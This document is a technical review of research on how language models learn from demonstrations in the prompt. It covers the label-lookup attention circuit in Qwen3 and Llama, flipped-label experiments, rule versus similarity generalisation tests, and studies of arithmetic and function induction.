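Gao and Gao used invented labels and traced the process in much more detail. Their main account covers Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts with short sentences, at most twelve demonstrations and two classes in most tests. They also looked for the same parts in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B unless another model is named.

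### Pairs of prompts that differ in one place

Most of Gao and Gao's experiments use two prompts that match token for token except in one span. In one pair, a demonstration's sentence changes from pleasant to unpleasant but keeps its label. In another, "foo" and "bar" change places throughout. They use activation patching to measure how much of the difference in margin between the two prompts each internal value carries. As a control, they replace a sentence with another of the same class and length. This moves the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the model's answer depends on the class of a demonstrated sentence and very little on its wording.

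They chose each group of heads on one set of prompts, tested it on newly drawn prompts, and compared it with random heads from the same layers. Qwen has 1,152 heads, so some would show large effects on the first set by chance. Testing on new prompts guards against this.

Many of the prompts are simpler than the restaurant sentences. In one, the classes are just spelling patterns. Invented words ending in "-om", such as "kludom", have the label "quil", and words ending in "-ak" have the label "zorp". Later tests used more meaningful classes, such as animals versus food or English versus Spanish, and the same groups of heads were mostly responsible for the model's answers.

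### What a label token stores

By the time the model reaches the query, the residual stream at each label token contains the identity of the label and the class of the sentence before it. The label's identity comes from the token itself, and about twenty heads in the middle layers add the class by attending from the label token back to the sentence.

Later heads use the two pieces of information differently. Keys determine where a head attends and values determine what it copies, so Gao and Gao patched the keys and values separately at the label tokens. The table shows the change in margin, in nats, for the eight heads that select most sharply by class.

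| Difference between the prompts | Key vectors patched | Value vectors patched |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged throughout | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changed to the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The class therefore has its effect through the keys and the label through the values, as in a lookup table where each entry has a key to search by and a value to return. These effects vary a lot in size between models. Changing one sentence's class moved the margin by 2.87 nats in Qwen but only 0.23 in Llama.

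Cho and colleagues found that the heads that copy a text's summary into its label token were just as active when the label was wrong, so these heads seem to copy the summary whether or not the label is correct. With ordinary label words, however, the text's class was easier to read from the label token when the label was correct than when it was wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest that the label's meaning and the text's summary partly overlap in the residual stream, so a wrong label weakens the summary stored with it. This would help explain why a few wrong labels often do little harm. Invented labels have no usual meaning that could interfere in this way.

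### Matching the query

The model also has to identify the query's class. In Qwen, two heads in neighbouring layers account for 40% of the effect of switching the query to the other class, whereas random pairs account for less than 4%. In SmolLM3 and Llama, the effect is spread across more heads.

About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. They work like induction heads, but match on a sentence's class instead of a token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes fuzzy induction in Claude Haiku 3.5 as induction on the features a model has computed.

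When Gao and Gao removed twenty readers together, the margin fell by 0.74 nats, whereas removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. The margin averaged about 0.7 nats on these prompts, so removing the readers eliminated roughly all of it. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats.

They also tested the readers by patching. On prompts with rare-word labels, changing the class of a demonstration lowered the margin by 1.80 nats, and patching in the outputs of the twenty readers alone lowered it by 1.08, so these heads account for about sixty percent of the change. The corresponding heads accounted for all of the change in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

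The model uses so many heads partly because each has a weak output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers reduced the margin by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that. If weak outputs were the only reason, this amplification should have made up for the loss, so the removed readers must also carry information that the remaining three lack.

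Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough to choose the right label. They kept 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's heads, and replaced the others' outputs at the end of the prompt with outputs from similar prompts. The margin was higher than in the intact model, because many of the replaced heads had been lowering it. Keeping 189 random heads instead removed most or all of the margin. But an earlier, smaller set did no better than a random set when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text, so the result depends on the choice of replacement. The test also left earlier positions unchanged, so it covers how the model uses the table but not how the model builds it.

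Names like "reader" describe what heads do on these prompts. Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches the role inferred from a narrow task. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found that the head states tested in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights did not cleanly transfer a computation to a different prompt. Gao and Gao patched between almost identical prompts, which is a much easier test.

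### A formula for the readers' attention

An attention head has to put its attention somewhere, and when nothing matches, these heads put most of it on the first position in the prompt. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. The sink competes with the label tokens in the softmax, so the share $m$ of a reader's attention that reaches the matching labels should be

$$m = \frac{n_m e^{L}}{n_m e^{L} + (N-n_m) + r + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}}.$$

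Here $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt and $n_m$ is the number whose class matches the query. $L$ is the head's score for a matching label relative to a non-matching one, so each non-matching label has a weight of $e^0 = 1$. $L_{\text{sink}}$ is the score of the first position, and $r$ is the total weight of the remaining positions.

Take twelve demonstrations, six of which match, and suppose that $e^L$ is 8 and that $r + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}$ is 20. These numbers are only for illustration. The matching labels have a total weight of 48 and the non-matching ones 6, so

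$$m = \frac{48}{48+6+20} = \frac{48}{74} \approx 0.65.$$

With six classes, only two of the twelve demonstrations would match, and the share would fall to $16/(16+10+20)$, or about 0.35. The sharpest readers in Qwen showed a similar decline, from 0.6–0.8 with two classes to about 0.45 with six.

Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. Many of these heads put only a few hundredths of their attention on matching labels, so it is easy to get within 0.1 for them. Using the same constants to predict new prompts is a better test. With one demonstration per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

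The formula failed with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a limit of 0.07 for the median error, but the errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and more than nine in ten heads attended less to the matching labels than predicted. In the example above, going from six matches to nine should raise the share from 0.65 to $72/101$, or 0.71. One reader in Qwen instead gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. Each head seems to give matching labels a nearly fixed total share of its attention, which is split among more labels when demonstrations are added. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this, and it prevents their account from simply being extended to prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

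### A repeated label opens the lookup

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied an earlier label would usually be wrong. In these models, the lookup depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. Qwen gives the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The models can still retrieve a label that appears only once if other labels in the prompt repeat, so the lookup doesn't require extra evidence about that particular label.

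Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels. Later heads collect this information at the end of the prompt, where it forms a single direction in the residual stream. Gao and Gao call this direction a gate. When they added it to prompts without repeats in three strong readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. Adding random directions of the same size changed the relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

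Suppose a prompt has four different labels. The matching label has a weight of 8, the other three have a combined weight of 3, and the sink has a weight of 100. If we ignore all other positions, the formula gives the matching label $8/(8+3+100)$ of the attention, or 7%. Lowering the sink's score by 3 nats divides its weight by about 20, to 5, which raises the matching label's share to $8/16$, or 50%, even though its own weight is still 8.

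The gate is less well understood than the lookup. Removing the sixteen detector heads accounts for only about half the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeats. In SmolLM3, removing the corresponding heads moved the signal in the expected direction but raised the margin by 0.90 nats, apparently because those heads also do other things. The gate is also much weaker in Llama, which still answers with one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

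Such a gate might help explain the nonsense-label experiment described earlier, in which models preferred the nonsense words to "dog". Liu used five nonsense labels in eight demonstrations, so three appeared twice. If those models have a similar gate, the repeats would have activated the lookup even though the labels had no consistent meaning.

### Heads that oppose the latest label

Another 24 heads in Qwen's upper layers, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them roughly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22.

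Without these heads, however, the model is biased towards the last label in the prompt. The readers give more weight to recent demonstrations, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, and the opposing heads offset this bias. Cho and colleagues suggest a reason for it: models encode texts more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, so a recent demonstration looks like a better match than it is. The correction works on average but not for every prompt. Reordering the demonstrations left the average margin the same but changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

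It is unclear whether training produced these heads for this purpose. Gao and Gao expected that extra training on longer prompts, where a recency bias does more harm, would strengthen them. After 400 steps of this training, removing the heads raised the margin by 1.32 nats, about the same as the 1.44 nats after training on short prompts.

### Flipped labels as a contest

When the labels are ordinary words, the lookup has to compete with what the words mean. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running each prompt once with the usual labels and once with the labels flipped. Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the words' meaning. They support the same answer when the labels are normal and opposite answers when the labels are flipped:

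$$\text{usual margin} = R + P, \qquad \text{flipped margin} = R - P.$$

For Qwen3-4B the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ is half their sum, about 2.87, and $P$ is half their difference, about 2.52. A positive flipped margin means that the model followed the demonstrations. The table gives the results in nats for four model sizes from the same family.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
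|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with usual labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| $R$, from the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| $P$, from the words' meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Fall in margin from removing each reader in turn, summed | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Rise in $P$ from removing each opposing head in turn, summed | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

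In the smallest model, the two influences cancel out. Both grow with model size, but the demonstrations' influence grows faster, and the 8-billion-weight model gives the flipped answer nearly three times the probability of the usual one. Even the smallest model in this family has readers, opposing heads and a working gate, but the balance between them changes with size. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had described following flipped labels as an ability that emerges in large models.

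Gao and Gao emphasize the heads that suppress the words' meaning, because their combined effect rises with each increase in model size, as does the flipped margin. But the combined effect of the reader heads also rises with each increase. Four models are too few to tell which group matters more, and adding up the effects of removing heads one at a time doesn't show the effect of removing them all together.

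In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, which had extra training to follow instructions, $R$ and $P$ were both more than 2.5 times as large as in the original, but their ratio was almost the same.

Liu found signs of a similar conflict inside Llama-3.2-1B when every demonstration had the label "cat" and the query described a dog. Liu applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the middle layers, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on nearly every prompt, but by layer 14 of 16 it did so on none. With a balanced mix of labels, the share of prompts where "dog" scored higher also fell, to 49%, so the uniform labels explain only part of the reversal. In another small model, Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a balanced prompt recovered 98% of the lost probability.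 This is consistent with information copied from the demonstrations overriding the model's earlier answer in the late layers.

The contest also fits some of Krishna Kumar's results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy on sentiment by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. But a simple contest would not predict the result on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The model scored only 40.6% without demonstrations, which suggests that the labels' usual meanings had little influence on its answers. Flipped demonstrations should then have easily outweighed those meanings, yet they raised accuracy on the original labels to 71.6%. They may have made the task clearer and so strengthened the usual answers as well as the flipped ones. If so, $P$ depends partly on the demonstrations and is not simply a fixed preference that the model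 brings to the prompt.

### Two small copies of the circuit

Gao and Gao tested their account by building a three-layer transformer and setting its weights by hand. Its heads store classes and labels, detect repeats, and match the query as described above. On prompts without repeated labels, 67% of the readers' attention went to the sink and the margin was 0.24 nats. Adding the gate signal moved all of that attention off the sink and raised the margin to 0.73 nats. This shows that the proposed parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that training would produce them.

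They therefore also trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial language. Each word belonged to two of eight hidden classes, and the three words in each sentence shared exactly one class. The labels changed with every prompt, so the model could not memorise them. It learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps, and it stored and matched classes much as the larger models do. One or two readers were enough, because single heads in such a small model can strongly affect the answer.

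No gate appeared in the first six training runs, in which copying a matching label was always right, whether or not any label repeated. Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that the correct answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five new runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

The margin on prompts without repeats fell from around 9 or 10 nats to about 2, but this was to be expected, because a model trained on unpredictable answers will be less confident about them. The internal measurements are more informative. A direction in the residual stream now distinguished the two sorts of prompt with 81–100% accuracy, compared with 45–62% in the earlier runs. Pushing the stream along this direction changed the answers in all four runs, though only modestly in two. The experiment supports the idea that models develop a gate when copying would often be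 a mistake, but it is still unknown whether the large models developed theirs for the same reason.

### What the lookup depends on

For this task, the evidence favours pattern matching on an abstract key. This kind of lookup can seem like following a rule whenever the model already represents the relevant class.

It also limits what the model can learn. Some features, including word parity (an odd-or-even property), the third letter of a word, and rules about digits, never worked as keys, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gao and Gao found that a linear readout could not recover any of these features at the end of the prompt. When they wrote the missing class into both the label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy on parity rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it into only one of them did not help.

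The lookup could therefore use a class that the model had failed to supply. But the experimenters had done the difficult part by sorting the words by parity. To learn the procedure, a model would have had to work out from the demonstrations that parity mattered, compute it for the query and choose the label. These models did not do this, at least with twelve demonstrations or fewer. The link between poor representation and failure is still a correlation across a few features.

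Gao and Gao report no step that resembles fitting a rule or updating weights by gradient descent. However, a single gradient step can amount to a lookup weighted by similarity, as derived in the first section. Further steps would differ, because each would correct the errors left by the one before. Nothing in the circuit appears to make such corrections.

The model may use something closer to a learning algorithm earlier, when it forms the features that the readers match. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept images, using three invented labels with three example images per label. In Ministral 3, a model with 3 billion weights, the information that separated the classes occupied about 32 dimensions at first and about 10 by the middle layers. Accuracy was 82.4%. Removing the 15 most important dimensions lowered it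 by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random dimensions lowered it by 1.9 points.

They proved that a simplified transformer can compress images in this way by comparing them with one another, with each layer performing one step of gradient descent. The steps move the images towards their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They also report evidence of a similar process in trained models. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that models encoded a sentence better when more demonstrations came before it. The prompt may therefore help shape the keys as well as fill in the table. But principal components depend only on the inputs, so this learning would make the model better at identifying similar examples without giving it a rule that connects them to their labels.

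## Does a model generalise by rule or by similarity to the examples?

On most queries, a lookup by similarity and a rule inferred from the demonstrations give the same answer, because inputs that fall under the same rule tend to resemble each other. Telling them apart requires a query on which they give different answers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) bases such a test on psychology experiments on how people learn categories.

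### The partial-exposure test

The learner sees three objects with invented names. A purple circle and a purple diamond are both "feps", and a green diamond is a "dax". The learner must then name a green circle. Colour alone accounts for all three names, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule answers "dax". A learner that compares it with each object has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps.

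In general terms, the learner sees AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then has to label BX. In the example, A is purple, B is green, X is a circle and W is a diamond. The exposure is partial because the learner has seen X only with A.

A learner might also go by colour simply because colours are easier to pick up than shapes. Dasgupta and colleagues checked for this by leaving out AW. Colour and shape then predict the labels equally well, so any leaning towards one of them is a bias for that feature. In another condition they left out AX, so that the learner had never seen X at all. Rule and similarity both favour "dax" in that case. They measured reliance on similarity as

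$$(\text{accuracy on BX without AX}) - (\text{accuracy on BX with AX}).$$

A rule learner scores zero, because AX fits the colour rule and gives no reason to change it.

One of their tests used film reviews. A review's sentiment determined its label, and the irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". An LSTM, an older kind of network, classified the held-out combination correctly 84% of the time when trained without the AX reviews but only 30.1% of the time when trained with them, even though they were correctly labelled. The word "film" was also easier for the network to learn than sentiment, which made the problem worse. But the network learned by changing its weights, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a prompt.

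### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used the test to compare the two directly. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial stimuli. Each stimulus was a vector, with one half representing each feature. In one version, the labels stayed fixed throughout training and the prompt contained no useful information, so the transformers had to store the labels in their weights. These transformers labelled BX entirely by the rule.

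In the other version, the classes and labels changed with every sequence, so the transformers had to read them from the 12 labelled stimuli in the prompt. This training rewarded rules and similarity equally. On BX, the transformers gave the label of AX and the label of BW equally often, as expected if they generalised purely by similarity. The prompt included a third label, so Chan and colleagues could rule out random guessing.

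Chan and colleagues then tested language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. The prompts described objects with a colour word and a shape word and gave them nonsense labels. The largest model tended to label objects by colour even when colour and shape predicted the label equally well, so they measured changes from that baseline. The model relied more on whichever feature the demonstrations made predictive, so its generalisation was partly rule-based. The effect was weaker with 7 billion weights and almost absent with 1 billion.

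Making the small transformers bigger did not produce this effect, but a transformer trained on sequences that could be solved only by the rule learned to apply it to new sequences. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains enough rule-like structure to teach large models to do the same. The experiment doesn't show this, because its training sequences were not ordinary text and had the same partial-exposure form as the test. Three language models from 2022 are also a small sample for inferring a trend with size.

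The contrast between prompt and weights also does not always hold. The LSTM above relied on similarity even though it learned in its weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained on new facts can fail at simple reversals of those facts, and sometimes generalise better when the facts are in the prompt.

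### A lookup that acts like a rule

The test assumes that a lookup gives both features equal weight, but an attention head need not do so. Suppose its weight for a demonstration is multiplied by $e^a$ if the first feature matches the query and by $e^b$ if the second one does. For the query BX, BW matches on the first feature, AX on the second and AW on neither. If each appears once, the rule's label has probability

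$$p = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b + 1}.$$

With $a = b = 2$ this is 0.47, close to a tie, and with $a = 4$ and $b = 0$ it is 0.96. The head matches and copies in both cases, but in the second its behaviour would look like rule following. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly describe rules and similarity as two ends of a continuum, with a learner using fewer of the available features at the rule end and more at the similarity end.

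So it matters how $a$ and $b$ get their values. Training can set them. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that a small transformer classified new inputs from its prompt with 78.3% accuracy. When the researchers froze the parts that determine which tokens its attention heads draw on, so that training could not adjust its measure of similarity, accuracy fell to 49.6%, which is chance. But weights fixed by training cannot adapt to the prompt. A model with $a = 4$ and $b = 0$ would classify by colour even when the demonstrations showed that shape determined the label.

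To learn the rule from the prompt, a model has to adjust the weights to the demonstrations. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model suggest that it did so to some extent. With fixed weights of $a = b = 2$, a lookup gives the rule's label a probability of 0.50 when the prompt contains only AX and BW. Adding AW lowers this to 0.47, because AW adds a small amount to the other label's total. In the language model, adding AW raised the probability of the rule's label for both features.

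Repeated examples could also cause such a rise. In the artificial sequences, Chan and colleagues showed BW twice as often as the other combinations to balance the labels, and in a simple vote this repetition alone would raise 0.47 to 0.64. The small transformers behaved the same way without the repetition, but for a language model, a rise is clear evidence of adjusted weights only if the prompt contains each combination equally often.

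Gradient descent illustrates how demonstrations could set the weights. Write A as −1 and B as +1, W as −1 and X as +1, and let the label be −1 for the A objects and +1 for BW. A linear predictor $u_1x_1 + u_2x_2$ starts at zero and takes steps of size 1/3 on the squared error used in the first section:

| Steps taken | $u_1$, first feature | $u_2$, second feature | Prediction for BX |
|---|---|---|---|
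| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 8/9 | 0 | 8/9 |

A single step is only a lookup weighted by similarity. It puts some weight on the second feature because X has appeared only with the label −1. The next step uses the remaining errors to remove that weight completely. The label-lookup circuit does not appear to make this correction. A model that did would have learned from the prompt which feature matters, and it would make little difference whether we called the result a rule or a well-adjusted lookup.

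### Right answers without the right rule

Another way to test for a rule is to ask the model to state it. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) generated rules for transforming lists of numbers, such as replacing $[A, B, C]$ with $[B+C, B+C, C]$, which turns $[3, 4, 7]$ into $[11, 11, 7]$. They showed models five examples of a rule, then asked them either to state it or to apply it to a new list. On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time but gave the correct output 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

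Li and colleagues tested whether outputs are just easier to guess than rules by altering one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 74% on stating rules and 77% on outputs, so its outputs depended on the examples just as much as its stated rules did. When they asked GPT-4o to write down a rule before applying it, its accuracy on lists was 56%, compared with 76% when it answered directly.

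Li and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at reasoning by rules, but their results show only that a model can give a correct output without stating the rule correctly. The model might still compute a rule internally and fail to put it into words, much as people speak grammatically without being able to explain the grammar.

Li and colleagues got more direct evidence by varying the distance between the examples and the query. They defined the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position, so $[3, 3, 7]$ and $[3, 4, 7]$ are 1 apart. In near examples, every number was within 1 of the number in the same position in the query. In partly near examples, only some numbers were, and in far examples, none were. They also presented the same rules as everyday word problems, as Python functions and, in adapted form, as strings of letters. The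 table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, with five examples and five numbers in each list.

| Examples in the prompt | Lists | Word problems | Code | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66 | 36 | 71 | 46 |
| Near | 84 | 52 | 84 | 63 |
| Partly near | 69 | 35 | 72 | 50 |
| Far | 49 | 23 | 57 | 36 |

Accuracy falls with distance from the examples, as pattern matching predicts, but copying cannot account for all the correct answers. The example $[3, 3, 7] \to [10, 10, 7]$ closely matches the query $[3, 4, 7]$, but its output is wrong for that query, so the model has to adjust it. Even when every example was far from the query, GPT-4o produced the exact list of five numbers about half the time, far more often than guessing would.

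Near examples might also make the rule easier to infer, since two lists that differ by 1 in a single position show what that position does. To check this, Li and colleagues took cases the model had answered correctly and tested it on other inputs with the same examples. With near examples, accuracy could exceed 90% on inputs within 1 of the original query, but in one case it was only about 50% over the full range of inputs. The correct rule for these simple operations, such as adding, copying and swapping, would have worked equally well on every input, so in many cases the model had not inferred it.

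A model that fails on inputs far from its examples may still have learned a rule. If the third number is 7 in every example, "keep the third number" and "write 7" fit equally well, and a model that learns the wrong one will succeed only on inputs close to the examples. Li and colleagues found that accuracy over the full range improved when the examples were more spread out, which fits this explanation because a wider spread rules out more of the wrong rules.

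### Cases and steps in arithmetic

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested for the same dependence on neighbours by removing them from the training data. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to add numbers from 0 to 99, but left out a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50. When they left out sums at random instead, GPT-2 learned addition perfectly, even from 70% of the sums. With the square missing, it trained on more than 95% of the sums but failed on those in the middle of the square, which were furthest from any in the training data.

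When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the addition digit by digit, it failed on different sums. It could add 42 and 43, but not 47 and 48, which requires working out 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. No sum in the training data had needed that step. So GPT-2 did follow a procedure, but it had memorised each step as a separate case. People also memorise sums of single digits, and Hu and colleagues allow for this by counting reasoning as rule-based if it relies on a finite set of basic steps that training data can easily cover.

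Their method can give different results for the same operation. They further trained Llama-2-7B, a larger pretrained model, to add in base 9 (digits 0 to 8), and its accuracy did not clearly drop in the square of examples left out of training. When they replaced the digits with the letters A to I, the drop returned, although the arithmetic was the same. Familiarity with digits from earlier training had apparently made up for the missing examples.

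These experiments concern learning in the weights, but Hu and colleagues also tested learning from prompts. GPT-3.5 had to add three-digit numbers in base 9, which it could rarely do without demonstrations. Each prompt contained ten worked solutions, five with random numbers and five that differed from the query in a single digit. The researchers removed every possible combination of solutions from each group in turn. In all 14 problems they analysed, the similar solutions contributed much more to accuracy than the random ones.

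They had picked those 14 problems because demonstrations helped greatly with them, so the result may not be typical. It also has more than one possible explanation. A worked solution to a problem that differs from the query by one digit contains nearly all the column sums the query needs. GPT-3.5 could have copied most of the answer from it, but such a solution would also help a model that was following the steps and was unreliable at base-9 sums. When the prompt spelled out the rules for each step, GPT-3.5 did much better on base-9 addition than with ordinary worked solutions, so it could apply a procedure that it had apparently failed to infer from examples.

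### Inputs unlike the demonstrations

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is one of the largest studies of this kind. De Wynter collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a series of moves leads through a maze. The inputs were artificial, which limited how much the models could rely on familiar text. De Wynter gave the models up to 100 demonstrations and tested them on inputs from the same distribution as the demonstrations and from four increasingly different ones. He deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned a task would score about 95%.

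De Wynter also trained three simple methods (nearest-neighbour lookup, a decision tree and a small neural network) on five of the tasks, and the table shows whichever did best. All figures are percentages. The averages use the best type of prompt and number of demonstrations for each task, and two of the averages leave out models that ran out of tokens.

| Task | Best language model | Average of the language models | Best simple method |
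|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 90 | 80 | 95 (neural network) |
| Finding a fixed pattern in a string | 96 | 94 | 87 (nearest neighbour) |
| Recognising a reversed string | 77 | 61 | 72 (nearest neighbour) |
| Checking operations on a stack | 92 | 73 | 72 (nearest neighbour) |
| Checking a vending machine's balance | 94 | 81 | 84 (decision tree) |

The simple methods beat the average language model on three of the five tasks. But they learned from 2,000 examples, while the language models had at most 100, so the comparison doesn't show that the language models learned less from each example. On the task about even numbers of zeros, the most similar string is often misleading because changing a single digit can change the answer, but GPT-4o still reached 90%. It may have applied a procedure it had already learned, since the best prompts usually included a description of the task.

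De Wynter also replaced the words of the instructions with random ones. Accuracy started low, but with enough demonstrations it nearly matched its level with normal instructions. The models evidently got something from the demonstrations that did not depend on the wording of the instructions.

In another variation, every demonstration had a negative label, and GPT-4o did as well as before or better. This is weaker evidence that the labels hardly mattered than it seems. Half the test cases were negative, so a model that always gave the negative answer would score 50%. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-4o averaged only 43–58% over all nine tasks, depending on the prompt.

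For most prompts, accuracy fell only slightly as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations. The decline was steepest for prompts that asked for reasoning steps, on average more than three times as steep as for prompts with only demonstrations. GPT-4o was affected much more than GPT-4 Turbo. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but that it relies on statistical regularities in the prompt and is not robust.

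The decline alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because some of the shifts also made the inputs harder, for example by changing the size of the maze. Even a model with the right procedure could make more mistakes on harder inputs. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps by default, but expects that they would do better and still be brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

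Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, found a way to distinguish a failure to infer a rule from a failure to carry it out. They studied a small network, not a transformer or a language model, that solves puzzles with coloured grids from three demonstrations. In one puzzle, it had to extend a line to the edge of the grid. The demonstrations covered distances of 1 to 3, and the network solved all 48 test cases at distances of up to 8. It generalised less well when sorting bars by height. After demonstrations with two to four bars, it was almost always right with five bars but solved only 1 of 24 cases with eight.

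The researchers then kept the test inputs exactly the same and changed one demonstration so that it was as complex as the test:

| Task | Solved with simpler demonstrations | Solved with one demonstration as complex as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting eight bars | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Finding cells inside five nested frames | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The network could do the nested-frames task and had only failed to extend the rule to greater depth. When sorting eight bars, it still failed almost half the time after seeing an example of that length, so much of the difficulty was in the sorting itself. The network had trained on many puzzles of this general type, so its successes show that it could extend familiar operations but don't show that it invented new ones.

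### The comparison with people

Dasgupta and colleagues cite decades of experiments in which people generalise both by rule and by similarity to remembered examples, though people typically follow the rule on the partial-exposure test. Similarity can be the better choice when a few examples provide too little evidence for a rule, or when exceptions are common and a rule applied everywhere would give wrong answers. A model that sometimes answers from similar examples may therefore be doing what a person would do.

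In some cases, though, people generalise by grammatical form where models do not. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and language models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences. The things that did the blorking were all white and the things they blorked were all red, which fits no known English verb. They then tested whether the learners could put the nouns in the right places in passive sentences such as "The ... has always been blorked by the ...". People did about as well on passives as on actives. All the models did worse on passives, and they succeeded only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, as when people blorked drinks.

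The models had at most about 3 billion weights and learned the verb through further training, while the people learned it from 12 practice sentences. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a large model would do with the same sentences in its prompt. But it is some evidence against the idea that learning in the weights reliably produces rules, although it did in Chan and colleagues' small transformers.

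### One model, both kinds of answer

A model's way of generalising can also change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested OLMo3 models throughout training on prompts where the pattern in the example answers conflicts with the task. In one prompt, the example answers are 1, 2 and 3 and the query is 68 − 60, so continuing the sequence gives 4 and doing the arithmetic gives 8. On tests like this, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout.

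A single further training step hardly changed the answers, so these swings were not random noise between steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints, or saved stages of training, reduced the swings but did not remove them. The researchers suggest that circuits for copying patterns and circuits for doing tasks compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the most recent training data influences which kind prevails. The 7-billion-weight model copied the pattern much more consistently, and on a letter-counting version it stayed near 0% throughout training.

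A checkpoint that did the task on one dataset often copied the pattern on another, although the larger models were more consistent. So a result from one checkpoint on one task is weak evidence about how a model generalises, as is a comparison between a few models of different sizes. The tests also leave out the hardest part of procedure learning, because any model that can answer 8 can already subtract and only has to recognise the task and avoid copying the pattern.

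## Can a model infer a function whose answers appear nowhere in the prompt?

A model cannot copy an answer that the prompt does not contain. An experimenter can therefore test whether a model infers a function by demonstrating an unfamiliar one and choosing a query whose answer appears in none of the demonstrations. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used sums whose answers are all one too high: 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?. A model answers 6 if it recognises addition but ignores the errors, and 5 if it copies from the nearest demonstration. To answer 7, it has to add the numbers and then add one, a step it can learn only from the demonstrations.

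Ye and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 100 of these problems, with numbers up to 999 and as many as 32 demonstrations. They left out any demonstration that had the same answer as the query. Thirty-two answers spread over a thousand numbers are about 30 apart on average, so copying the closest one would almost never give the right answer. All six models improved with more demonstrations, and Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight.

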